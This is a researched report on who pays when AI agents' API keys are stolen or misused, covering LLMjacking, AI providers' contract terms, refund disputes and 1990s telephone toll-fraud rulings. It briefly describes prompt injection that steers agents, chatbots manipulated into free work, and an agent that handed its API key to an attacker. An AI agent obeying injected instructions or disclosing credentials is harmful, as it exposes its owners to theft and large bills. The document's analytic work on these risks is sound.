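# Who Should Bear the Losses When AI Agent Credentials Are Stolen or Misused

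## How agent credentials are stolen or misused, and what is lost

An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that takes actions on its own, such as running code, calling other companies' services or buying things. To do this, it must hold credentials, which are secrets that prove to a service that a request comes from an account entitled to make it. A thief who copies a credential can use the service as if the account were the thief's own. An attacker who gains control of the agent can use its credentials without copying them. The companies that sell access to AI models (the providers) now write contracts that make the customer, meaning the person or organization billed for the account, bear nearly all the cost of this usage and any other damage that follows. People disagree about whether the customer should bear these losses.

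### How a key becomes a line of credit

Most credential theft and misuse involves API keys. An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs connect to, and a key is a long string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* likens these keys to passwords and adds that they often don't expire, so a thief can use one until somebody revokes it. In *LLMjacking* (2026), the security engineer Marc David compares a key to a credit card number, because anyone who holds it can spend on the account.

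Whoever holds a key can run up charges for tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, providers charge by the token because nobody can predict how long a conversation with a model will run or how much an automated job will consume. Many providers also set no ceiling on an account, because a ceiling might interrupt a customer's work, and they bill for usage at the end of a cycle. A key to such an account therefore works like an open line of credit, and the customer may learn of a theft only when the bill comes. Some AI accounts do have a spending limit, though on others the "limit" only sends a warning.

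Agents add to the exposure because an agent that works across many systems needs a credential for each, and it often reads them from files on a developer's laptop. GitGuardian (2026), which scans code for leaked secrets, counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than a year earlier. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools), where the documentation often recommends placing credentials directly in the file. About 3.2% of code changes that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets, twice the usual rate, although GitGuardian allows that human mistakes may lie behind many of these leaks. Of the secrets that were valid in 2022, 64% still had not been revoked by 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its figures count leaked keys,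 which may not have been stolen, rather than money lost.

Agents also run unattended, sometimes overnight, and a useful job can consume an enormous number of tokens. Customers who depend on them therefore want high usage limits so that jobs don't stop halfway, but those limits also let a thief use more tokens.

### Four cases that raise different questions of blame

**The customer leaks the key.** Developers leak keys by publishing code that contains them, falling for phishing messages, or misconfiguring servers. Experienced people do it too. In July 2025, Krebs on Security, a security news site, reported that an employee of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had leaked a key for xAI, Musk's AI company. In May 2026, it reported that a contractor for the US government's cybersecurity agency had kept a public code archive containing credentials to highly privileged government cloud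 accounts. *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes about 100,000 successful requests in one day on an account that had been almost idle for a month.

**The provider or another supplier exposes it.** For example, Google told developers for over a decade that the API keys they used for services such as Maps were not secrets, and instructed them to paste the keys into the public source of their web pages. Google then launched an API for Gemini, its AI model. If anyone on a team switched that API on, the team's existing Maps key could start working for Gemini too, without warning. Joe Leon of the security company Truffle Security reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that a search of an archive of public web pages from November 2025 found 2,863 live keys of this kind, including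 some of Google's own. One had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Google first said the behavior was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug on December 2, 2025, after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own sites. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys of the old type on June 19, 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting all keys of that type by September. Affected customers had followed Google's instructions exactly. Sometimes credentials are stolen through a different supplier. Unit 42 describes poisoned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that steal credentials from a developer's machine and then copy themselves into whatever that developer publishes next.

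**An attacker steers a valid agent.** The credential stays with its owner in this case. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) mentions a milder, related misuse, in which people manipulate customer-support chatbots into writing code for them at the company's expense. An attacker can gain much more from an agent with access to a payment account or a customer database. Every request comes from the right account with the right key, so a check for unauthorized users will not detect the attack.

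**The agent overspends by mistake.** Suppose an agent repeats a failing request all night, or misreads an instruction and orders a hundred of something instead of ten. The provider did the work, and the customer's own software asked for it. Rules about fraud help little because nobody committed fraud, but the bill may shock the customer as much as one caused by theft.

Real incidents can fall under more than one of these cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes one example (METR, 2026). In March 2026, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The researcher had built the application largely by prompting an AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. Over the next three weeks, the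 attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access.

Nobody noticed, for reasons that other heavy users of agents will recognize. METR's staff were used to very large workloads and frequent odd error messages, and the internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider was rejecting for exceeding its rate limits. The developer of the models had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key. METR owed nothing, but Woollacott (2026) points out in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that others might not have been so lucky. The $600,000 is also the value of the credits, which may be much more than the developer spent to supply the computing. The leak began with METR's researcher, the agent gave up the key, and the missing limit was up to the provider, so a rule that depends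 on finding a single culprit would be hard to apply.

### What the losses are

**Usage charges**, the provider's bill for model use, are the easiest loss to measure, and in 2026 they became large enough to make news. The security firm Sysdig coined the name "LLMjacking" in 2024 for the theft of paid access to large language models (LLMs). By February 2026, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin was describing a black market in a piece titled *LLMjacking* (Morin 2026), whose subtitle includes "Black Market Reality." On November 2, 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and findings from Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

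Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. At other organizations, charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Some victims had never used the AI service. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes several incidents in which attackers broke into an ordinary cloud account and enabled the AI models themselves. In a similar case studied by the security company CrowdStrike, the intruder was at first blocked from the models, then raised the account's permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

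One person could not use 500,000 calls in a working day, but a reseller with many subscribers could. These resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers" and Unit 42 calls "transfer stations", run gateways that pool access from many accounts and sell it cheaply. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers fed an exposed credential into one of these gateways within minutes, and the charges came to nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft. One reseller in Google's report, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night and believes it can make a profit only by using them. That inference may be too strong, because *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found other resellers that use free trial credits and start-up grants collected through fake accounts.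 *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to start preferring this business to cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on other people's machines, which costs victims money far more slowly.

Google, Unit 42 and Kirk each mention a bill of nearly $1 million without naming the victim, so they may be describing the same incident. The figures may also be skewed, because the firms that victims call in an emergency see the worst thefts, and most of these firms sell protection against them. Smaller bills may do more harm to the people who get them. Kirk mentions a software architect who opened a bill for $25,000. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, describes a three-person team in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month. Its stolen key ran up more than $82,000 in 48 hours, about 38 years of normal spending, and the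 team faced possible bankruptcy. Truffle Security heard from a Canadian small-business owner with a $10,000 bill and a developer with a $1 million bill, though both cases are self-reported.

**Money or data taken through the agent** is a separate loss, and often a worse one. The exposed Google keys that Leon found gave access to their owners' billing and to files the owners had uploaded to Gemini. Intruders in Google's cases copied private code and searched it for more credentials, according to The Hacker News. Techzine warns that attackers can browse a company's file systems and query its databases through agent tool connections left exposed. An agent with a payment account can also send money away. A provider can cancel a usage charge, losing the computing it supplied and any profit it expected, but it can't undo the copying of a customer list or a payment that has reached a stranger's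 bank.

**Harm to third parties** falls on people who hold neither the account nor the key. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, argues in Sugue that securing AI access also protects the wider community from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks", because criminals use stolen model access to attack others. Kirk adds that such attacks are much harder to trace to their source. Customers of the resale shops, some of them developers looking for a bargain, may also be harmed. Unit 42 warns that the shops' operators can monitor customers' sessions and mine them for sensitive data. Most of these people have no contract with the provider or with the customer whose key the thief used, so the terms between those two cannot settle what anyone owes them.

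### Who might pay

Unit 42 finds that victims have very little recourse to recover what AI services bill them for stolen usage, so although the thief ought to pay, in practice the loss falls on someone else. That could be the customer, the provider, or another supplier between them, such as a cloud platform that resells the models or a company that makes the agent software. Insurers and payment companies may cover losses for any of them.

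Two ideas from economics recur in the argument over who should bear the loss. The least-cost avoider is the party that could prevent or limit a loss at the lowest cost. Many writers on law and economics would put the loss on that party, because it then has a reason to take the precaution. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. It can affect both customers who expect a refund for every stolen key and providers who collect the full price of stolen usage.

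There are four main views on who should bear the losses. The first is that whoever holds the credential should pay for everything done with it, as American businesses have generally had to pay for toll fraud, the long-distance calls that outsiders made through a company's telephone switch. The second is that the provider should bear everything above a small fixed amount, as US law requires of card issuers when a thief uses a credit card. The third is that who pays should depend on whether the provider offered reasonable security and whether the customer used it, which is roughly how US law treats banks and businesses after a fraudulent wire transfer. The fourth is that contracts, competition and insurance should determine who pays, with customers who want protection choosing a provider that offers it or buying a policy that covers the loss.

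## What AI providers' contracts say and who gets refunds

Current contracts follow the view that whoever holds the credential should pay. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account" and for the fees the account incurs. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses and developers holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, including what end users do through the customer's own applications. Google Cloud (2025) specifically requires customers to keep API keys secure and holds them responsible for any use of the account.

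None of these clauses distinguishes use that the customer permitted from use by a thief. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because all three contracts also require the customer to promptly report a compromised account or unauthorized access. None of them offers relief from the charges in return for reporting.

Providers revise their contracts often, so the date of each version matters. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement took effect at the end of that month. A new version replaced it on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and records changes to them. The copy ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 still makes fees non-refundable, caps damages at twelve months of payments and sends disputes to arbitration. Google revised its main cloud terms at least six times between February and October 2026.

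The table covers business customers who buy directly from the three companies. Customers who use AI models through Amazon Web Services or Microsoft sign Amazon's or Microsoft's contract instead, which may divide the loss differently.

| | Anthropic, Commercial Terms | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement unless dated | Google Cloud, October 2025 terms unless dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for account activity | All activity and all fees (D.5, H.1) | All activities under the account (3.2) | Any use of the account, plus security of passwords and API keys (1.3) |
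| Duty to report compromise | Promptly, once the customer believes it has happened (D.5) | Promptly, on learning of unauthorized access (3.1) | Promptly, on learning of unauthorized use or access (3.1) |
| Refunds | No general rule; separate terms govern credits (H.1) | None, except where the law or the agreement provides (6.1; same in 2026) | Only for billing inaccuracies attributable to Google, and only as service credit (2.3) |
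| Time to dispute a bill | No billing deadline; 45 days to settle any dispute informally before arbitration (J.1) | 30 days from the invoice date (6.4) | Before the payment due date (2.3), by default 30 days from the invoice date (mid-2025 text) |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; no indirect losses (L.3) | Payments in the previous 12 months; the customer's own bill is exempt from the cap (14.2) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months (mid-2025 text); payment obligations exempt, still so in May 2026 |
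| Exception for the provider's own fault | None for negligence (L.3) | Gross negligence and willful misconduct; a breach of OpenAI's security measures also allows claims for indirect loss (14.1, 14.2) | Fraud, and anything the law does not let Google exclude (mid-2025 text) |
| Duty to monitor | None on either side | Customer must check its credit balance (2026 credit terms) | Customer must make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent and end unauthorized use (3.1) |

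### How the clauses apply to a stolen key

If a customer's public Maps key began working for Gemini because Google changed what such keys could do, the customer has a good complaint, since Google created the danger. But the refund clause in the Google Cloud terms covers "billing inaccuracies", and a bill for calls that were actually made is accurate. To recover any money, the customer would have to argue that Google broke the contract or was negligent, and the limit on damages would then apply.

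That limit is severe for small accounts. Under a twelve-month cap, a team that spends $180 a month could recover at most about $2,160 in damages, even if it proved that the provider was at fault. Google Cloud excludes payment obligations from the cap, so the same team could still owe $82,000 in usage charges, about 40 times Google's maximum liability to it. Anthropic's terms don't expressly exempt payment obligations, but the cap covers "damages", and an unpaid fee is ordinarily a debt rather than damages, so a customer probably couldn't use the cap to reduce a bill from a stolen key.

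It therefore matters whether the customer has already paid. A customer with an unpaid invoice can refuse to pay the disputed part and leave the provider to pursue it, but one who has paid must ask for a refund, possibly subject to a cap. Customers who pay Google by invoice normally have until the due date. Under the October 2026 text that ConductAtlas records, those who pay by card must pay at the end of the billing period "or when otherwise charged by Google". Small firms and individual developers are the most likely to pay by card, so they are also the most likely to have paid before anyone reviews their complaint.

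Another difficulty is that OpenAI gives customers thirty days from the date of an invoice to dispute it, regardless of when they discover the theft. That is enough time when a bill jumps from $180 to $82,000, but if a thief takes a little each month from a large account, the customer may not notice until the period for disputing the earlier invoices has closed.

Prepaying may limit a customer's loss to the credit in the account, but the customer may not be able to recover that credit once a thief has spent it. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) treat all sales of credit as final, let unused credit expire after a year, and make the customer "solely responsible" for verifying that OpenAI has deducted the right amount. Google refunds prepaid credit in some circumstances, such as when a customer has a legal right to cancel, but Google Cloud's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms* provide for a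 refund of the remaining balance, which would not include credit a thief has spent.

OpenAI's agreement gives customers the most recourse when the provider is at fault. The liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. If OpenAI fails to follow the security measures it has promised, the customer can also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, though only up to twelve months of payments. These terms would help a customer whose key leaked from OpenAI's own systems, but they do little for one who published the key by mistake. That customer would have trouble showing that the lack of a spending limit was gross negligence, because the contract never promised one.

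### Powers to stop a theft, and no duty to use them

All three companies may cut off an account while an attack is under way. Under the Google Cloud terms, Google can suspend service immediately if it suspects unauthorized third-party access. OpenAI can do so to prevent or end what it calls a "Security Emergency", and Anthropic can when it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services or an attack on them. Each clause uses the word "may", so a provider that saw the thief and did nothing would not have breached it. Anthropic also disclaims liability for customers' losses from a suspension, which removes one reason to hesitate before stopping a suspicious account.

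Google's October 2025 terms also let it bill a customer more often if it has evidence that the account is "potentially fraudulent". By September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, the terms had changed to let Google charge more often, or require the customer to buy credits in advance, if the customer poses a risk of non-payment or has acted dishonestly. These clauses protect Google against customers who don't pay. More frequent billing might alert a theft victim sooner, but it also takes the money sooner. Required prepayment could limit the victim's loss, although Google has no obligation to impose it for that purpose.

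### Claims by outsiders, and agents that buy things

The contracts also determine who pays when a third party sues. All three companies leave promises to indemnify (to cover another's legal costs and judgments) outside the liability cap, so this exposure is unlimited. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to write phishing emails and a victim sues the provider. Anthropic can require the customer to indemnify it against claims about inputs from, or rule-breaking use by, the "Customer" or its "Users", defined as the customer's own customers and end users. On a natural reading, a thief is neither a "Customer" nor a "User". OpenAI's clause covers claims related to "use of the Services in violation of this Agreement" without specifying whose use. Google's covers claims arising from any of the customer's projects, which could include what an intruder did inside one. It is uncertain whether a court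 would read the OpenAI and Google clauses to cover a thief's use, but the difference in wording matters to customers comparing providers.

Google and OpenAI both added AI agents to their terms in the autumn of 2026. On October 12, Google extended its list of prohibited uses and its customers' duty to indemnify to cover AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions of its agent features and for "transactions made on your behalf". Users must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. The last requirement leaves OpenAI out of disputes over mistaken purchases.

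Large customers may have better terms than these. Separately signed agreements override Google Cloud's standard terms, and a version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the buyer has contracted for. The refund is unrelated to theft, but it shows that a buyer with enough bargaining power can negotiate the standard terms, while a three-person company accepts them as written.

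### What happens when customers ask for their money back

Providers largely have discretion over whether to refund stolen usage. The public evidence on these refunds consists mostly of complaints by individual customers, nearly all of them Google's.

The best-known case is that of the three-person team in Mexico. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) puts the bill at $82,314.44 and dates the theft to February 11 and 12, 2026. The thieves used Gemini to generate text and images. The developers tried to negotiate relief, but Google had not adjusted the bill by March 5. dev.ua's *Stolen Gemini API key turned $180 account into $82,000* (2026) adds that Google refused to review the amount before they paid.

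According to Tom's Hardware, the developer said that Google cited its "Shared Responsibility Model" in their correspondence. Under this model, which is standard in the cloud industry, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there, including its keys. The developer complained that Google lacked basic guardrails against catastrophic usage. Others on Reddit suspected that the key was of a kind Google had once told customers they could publish.

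If the developers were right, shared responsibility is a poor reason for Google to refuse. The model divides precautions between provider and customer, but that alone doesn't make the customer liable for the whole bill when both have failed to take theirs. A customer who published a key on Google's instructions also did what the model required. If the key leaked through the developers' own carelessness, Google's position is much stronger. Refusing to review the amount before payment would still be odd, because Google Cloud invites good-faith disputes before the due date and charges no late interest on disputed amounts. Almost everything known about the case comes from the developers' side.

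A family tire shop in Brazil had a clearer grievance. According to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, the owner created a Google Maps key in 2021 and used it on the shop's public website, where the monthly bill was about $44. In late 2025 the owner built a small internal tool with Google's AI Studio and agreed to switch on the Gemini API. The old Maps key then worked for Gemini too, and the owner says there was no warning. On June 10, 2026, Google charged the shop's credit card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. Google's fix for such keys took effect nine days later.

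The owner approved the Gemini API, so Google may not be entirely at fault. But the shop had followed the older advice about Maps keys, and an ordinary customer would not expect a setting made for an internal tool to change what someone could buy with a four-year-old key on a web page.

Another forum post, *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* (2026), describes a bill from April 25, 2026, that Google's automated systems had flagged in an email about suspicious activity. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, had created the key automatically and without restrictions. The writer asked for a billing review and cited similar complaints elsewhere, for €54,000 in the EU, more than $67,000 in South Korea, and $4,368. These are unverified claims by people who want their money back. Still, the email is useful evidence that Google's systems could at least sometimes recognize abnormal use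 on an account that went on to owe money for it.

Press attention seems to help customers get refunds. In May 2026, The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quoted a customer who had learned of the charges through a series of emails, for $3,000, then $5,000, then $10,000. Google repaid customers that month after the outlet had written about them, though it may already have been reviewing their accounts. The person who wrote the April forum post evidently thought attention helped, citing the earlier cases and hoping for a similar response from Google's staff. A policy of refunding people who get into the news would be hard on victims who speak little English or don't know where to complain.

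These cases don't show what share of victims get refunds. Customers who were quietly repaid have little reason to post about it, which makes refusals look more common than they are, while reporters tend to follow up cases that end in a payment, which has the opposite effect. A fair comparison would also have to account for whether the customer leaked the key, how quickly the customer reported the problem, and whether the provider credited all or part of the bill, and only the providers have those records.

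There is even less public evidence about refunds from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under their terms, a thief's use of an account doesn't entitle the customer to a refund, though either company can choose to waive a bill. A customer deciding how much to spend on protection has to assume the contract will apply as written.

### Disputing the charge with the card issuer

A customer who paid by card can also seek a chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses a payment the cardholder disputes, but chargebacks offer less protection against charges for stolen AI usage than they seem to.

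Card rules protect customers most when a thief uses the card. In these cases the thief used an API key, and the provider charged the card with the customer's permission. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer authorizes it to charge the payment method on the account for all applicable fees. So if the customer disputes the charge as unauthorized, the provider can show the card issuer the contract and a log of requests made with the right key. The contracts also base billing on the provider's own measurements. OpenAI bills on "the usage calculated by OpenAI" and Google on its own measurement tools.

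The customer can say instead that the bill is wrong, or that the provider never delivered the service to the customer. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives a cardholder sixty days from the first statement showing an error to dispute it in writing, and the issuer must then investigate. The act generally doesn't cover credit extended for business purposes, but companies can still ask their issuer for a chargeback under the card networks' rules, where the outcome depends on the issuer's judgment and the provider's evidence. A consumer who uses a personal card for a hobby project is in a better position, but the question in both cases is whether permission to charge for an account includes charges that a thief ran up on it. The customer agreed to pay for "all activity", but a reasonable cardholder may not have understood that to include a stranger's 600,000 requests.

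Even if a customer wins the chargeback, the provider can still claim the fee and suspend the account in the meantime. Google Cloud charges interest of up to 1.5% a month on late payments. On the Mexican team's $82,314 bill, that is up to about $1,235 a month, nearly seven times what the team normally spent. Google can also recover collection costs, including lawyers' fees. A good-faith dispute sent to Google before the due date stops the interest, so a customer who disputes the charge only with the bank may be worse off than one who also writes to Google.

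Suspension can hurt more than the interest because a company can't easily switch cloud providers. The tire shop's website ran on Google Cloud, as do many small companies' databases and email. According to ConductAtlas, since September 2026 Google has also been able to suspend customers who pay by slower methods, such as bank transfer, if it judges that they may not pay. A small firm with a sudden five-figure bill might well look like a payment risk.

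### Whether the law limits these clauses

Each of the contracts contains at least one exception for mandatory law. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable "except as required by law", and Google's limits on liability do not apply where the law forbids them. How much these exceptions help a customer depends on where the customer is and whether the law treats the customer as a business.

Consumers get the most protection. The main EU directive on unfair contract terms, for example, covers contracts between businesses and consumers. The API terms are written for businesses. Anthropic's exclude consumer use, and its consumer products have separate terms. A student who opens an API account for a hobby therefore signs a commercial contract. The student could argue that private use should count as consumer use whatever the contract says, and a European court might agree, but a three-person company couldn't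 make that argument.

Australia is an exception because its unfair-terms law also protects small businesses. Google Cloud (2026) lists changes made on November 16, 2023, to comply with that law, including changes to the clauses on billing, payment disputes and refunds, and late payment. Google changed the main body of its terms as well as adding a section for Australian customers, so the law apparently affected customers elsewhere too. The terms still make the customer responsible for any use of the account. In the mid-2025 text, the Australian section raises Google's minimum cap on damages to 1,000 Australian dollars, which is small compared with the bills described above.

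American business customers must rely mostly on general contract law. California law governs Google's standard US contracts and Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe. California courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and a harshly one-sided result. A customer whose key was stolen can argue both, since nobody negotiates click-through terms and an unlimited bill for the customer is lopsided next to a $2,160 cap on the provider's liability. The provider would answer that the customer is a business that could have read the terms and protected its key. That answer is much less convincing if the provider changed what the key could do.

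A customer might also argue that "all activity" is ambiguous, since courts tend to read unclear words against the party that wrote them. Anthropic's contract weakens that argument with a clause under which neither party counts as the drafter.

Where a dispute is heard affects whether the public learns the outcome. Anthropic's customers must take disputes to a single arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin, and give up class actions, which are the usual way to make small claims worth a lawyer's time. OpenAI also requires arbitration. Under the mid-2025 text of the Google Cloud terms, customers in much of Asia and Latin America must arbitrate too, and even the existence of the case is confidential. Google's ordinary US customers sue in the courts of Santa Clara County, where judgments are public. Google also has the customers with the strongest cases, those who published a Maps key because Google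 told them to, so a public ruling on whether a provider can collect payment for stolen usage is most likely to come from one of them.

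## The view that the credential holder should pay

Good arguments support the view behind these contracts. The customer decides how many API keys to create, where to store them, which programs may use them and which employees can see them. The provider usually can't find out about these choices. When a request arrives with a valid key, only the customer can know whether anyone at the customer's company meant to send it. If customers could avoid a bill by blaming a thief, the provider would have to believe them all or investigate each claim, and most of the evidence would be on the customers' own machines.

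Another argument concerns fairness between customers. A provider that absorbs the cost of stolen usage will probably raise prices to recover it. A company that keeps its keys in a secure vault and checks its usage every morning would then help cover the losses of one that publishes its keys in public code. The careful company would also have less reason to keep paying for the vault.

American telephone companies made the same case in the early 1990s, when outsiders were making long-distance calls at businesses' expense. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, summarized their arguments in a November 1993 notice, transcribed online as *Telecom Fraud* (1994). AT&T argued that limiting customers' liability would remove their incentive to secure their telephone systems and so make the fraud more expensive. LiTel, a smaller long-distance company,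 said that long-distance companies couldn't tell genuine calls from fraudulent ones and would face enormous losses if they had to pay for the fraud. Allnet, another competitor, argued that telephone companies shouldn't have to insure customers against theft, and that if the FCC required this, they should be free to turn away risky customers.

Allnet's last point applies to AI as well. A provider that had to cover losses from theft might demand deposits, keep usage limits low or refuse new companies that have no security staff. Some small companies would rather have an account with a harsh contract than no account.

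### How strangers called out through a company's switch

Until the mid-1980s, thieves mostly attacked the telephone companies' networks. Some used a child's whistle to imitate the tones that controlled the switching equipment. As the companies fixed those weaknesses, thieves turned to the PBX (private branch exchange), the switch that connects a business's extensions to the public telephone network.

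Many PBXs had a remote access feature that let staff away from the office call in, often on the company's toll-free 800 number, enter an authorization code and get a dial tone. They could then call anywhere, and the long-distance company would bill the employer. An outsider needed only the number and the code to do the same. Some used computers to find the code, and others worked it out by hand, a method known as "finger hacking". The business then paid for the outgoing call and, if the thief had called in on the 800 number, for the incoming call too.

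The authorization code worked roughly like an API key, except that the customer's own switch checked it, so the long-distance company saw only a call from its customer's number.

Some of these systems were very easy to break into. In *Decision Granting Complaint and Finding Telephone Charges Unreasonable* (2010), which decided a similar dispute, the California Public Utilities Commission described an older case involving Jiffy Lube, a chain of car-service shops. The company's access code was "LUBE", and someone had posted the code and the 800 number on a computer bulletin board for hackers. A federal court made Jiffy Lube pay, and it is hard to see why anyone else should have.

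### Why the customers lost

Customers who refused to pay had to contend with AT&T's tariff, the schedule of prices and terms that the company had to file with the FCC. In *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Intrend Ropes & Twines, Inc.*, the federal judge McDade (1996) explained that a filed tariff has the force of law and that courts presume customers know its terms.

AT&T's tariff made customers pay for calls that "originated" at their numbers. Several customers argued that a stolen call originated at the thief's telephone. New York City made this argument about a $529,000 bill it received after one of its employees altered a PBX so that outsiders could call through it. The court pointed out that, on this reading, the city would owe nothing even when its own staff called in from outside and used the PBX with permission. Jiffy Lube made the same argument about a bill for nearly $56,000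 and also lost.

The leading FCC ruling is *Chartways Technologies v. AT&T*, from August 1993. AT&T had told Chartways that an unusual number of calls to Pakistan were coming from its PBX, and an investigation suggested that outsiders were using the remote access feature. Chartways refused to pay and complained to the FCC that the charges were unreasonable. The FCC ruled for AT&T because the tariff required payment for calls from the customer's number and made no exception for calls the customer hadn't authorized. Chartways had acknowledged that it could restrict calls into and out of its PBX at any time, and it had done nothing to detect or prevent the fraud. The FCC also found that AT&T couldn't tell whether a particular call was authorized or monitor these calls as they happened. Judge Keep (1995) quoted that finding in *AT&T Corp. v. Community Health Group* when ruling against another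 customer.

The FCC's reading of the tariff weakens AI customers' argument that "all activity" under an account excludes a thief's activity. AT&T's tariff didn't mention theft either, and the FCC concluded from this silence that the customer had to pay. The FCC also reasoned that a business with an 800 number invites calls from strangers, and so authorizes all of those calls in advance. By the same logic, a company that puts an AI chatbot on its public website would have to pay when visitors use the bot to write their code.

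In *Directel v. AT&T* (1996), the FCC put the burden of proof on the customer. Thieves had made outgoing calls through two of Directel's PBXs. To avoid paying for them, Directel had to show that it couldn't control the calls, that AT&T could have restricted them, or that AT&T had been negligent. Directel said it had no way to control the calls. But according to the California Public Utilities Commission, it offered no evidence about its security, and the fraud stopped promptly once its equipment suppliers took preventive measures. AT&T could therefore collect.

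The FCC's *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001) gives the fullest statement of the customer's position and of the reasons for rejecting it. In September 1999, AT&T noticed heavy calling from the New York area to the 800 number of Gerri Murphy Realty, a real estate agency in Georgia, and many international calls to places associated with fraud. It contacted the agency, but the fraudulent calls continued. AT&T said the agency at first declined to let it block the affected area codes, while the agency said it had done everything AT&T recommended. AT&T later sued for $90,270.89.

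The agency argued that AT&T should spread such losses across all its customers. The FCC disagreed, partly because AT&T sold plans that capped a customer's liability and put everyone else on a basic plan with its own cap. It also held that AT&T had no duty to warn customers about toll fraud or tell them about the plans, although it agreed that information about the plans would have been useful. AT&T's tariff made it liable to customers only for willful misconduct, so the agency had to show that AT&T had acted, or failed to act, knowing that harm would probably follow. That argument failed because AT&T had telephoned to warn the agency. The agency never challenged the willful misconduct clause, and the FCC didn't decide whether it was lawful.

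The FCC's reasoning about control was weaker. The outsiders had called out through a switching service that the agency bought from its local telephone company. The FCC acknowledged that the agreed facts didn't show that the agency physically controlled this system, but a few sentences later it found that the agency "had control" of it. It reasoned that the agency had installed the service without consulting AT&T and could have asked the local company to restrict outgoing calls.

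The courts stretched the idea of control further. In the case that McDade decided, Intrend, a rope and twine company, owed AT&T about $88,500 for calls made possible by a feature in the local telephone company's central office. Intrend hadn't subscribed to the feature and didn't know it was on. AT&T employees had at first assured Intrend that it wouldn't have to pay. An earlier judge in the case had refused to treat the calls as Intrend's. McDade reversed that decision because Intrend, not AT&T, had put the overall system together and could have asked the local company to turn the feature off.

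The health care provider in the case Keep decided bought its long-distance service from a company other than AT&T, but hackers placed $82,180.28 in calls over AT&T's network. Keep held that by failing to secure its telephones, the provider had "constructively" ordered AT&T's service and become its customer by accident.

The argument that the customer chose the equipment is strong against Jiffy Lube but much weaker against Intrend, which owed the money because of a feature it had never ordered. McDade comes close to saying that a customer controls whatever it could have asked about. A company can't ask about every setting in every service it buys, and today's cloud services have far more settings than a 1991 telephone system did.

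### Customers who had taken precautions

One day before it ruled against Chartways, the FCC ruled in favor of United Artists Payphone, which ran coin telephones in the New York area. United Artists had told the local phone company not to assign its phones a long-distance carrier. It also bought services meant to block or flag billable calls, programmed the phones to refuse calls outside the local area, monitored the traffic and reported anything suspicious. Thieves still made long-distance calls, and AT&T billed United Artists for them. The FCC ruled that United Artists owed nothing.

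The FCC later explained that both cases had depended on who was responsible for detecting and preventing the fraud. However, the legal ground for the United Artists ruling was narrower. AT&T's tariff applied only to customers who had ordered its service. United Artists hadn't ordered it, and because the company had taken reasonable precautions, the FCC wouldn't treat it as having done so through carelessness. A business that had signed up with AT&T, as Chartways had, couldn't use this defense.

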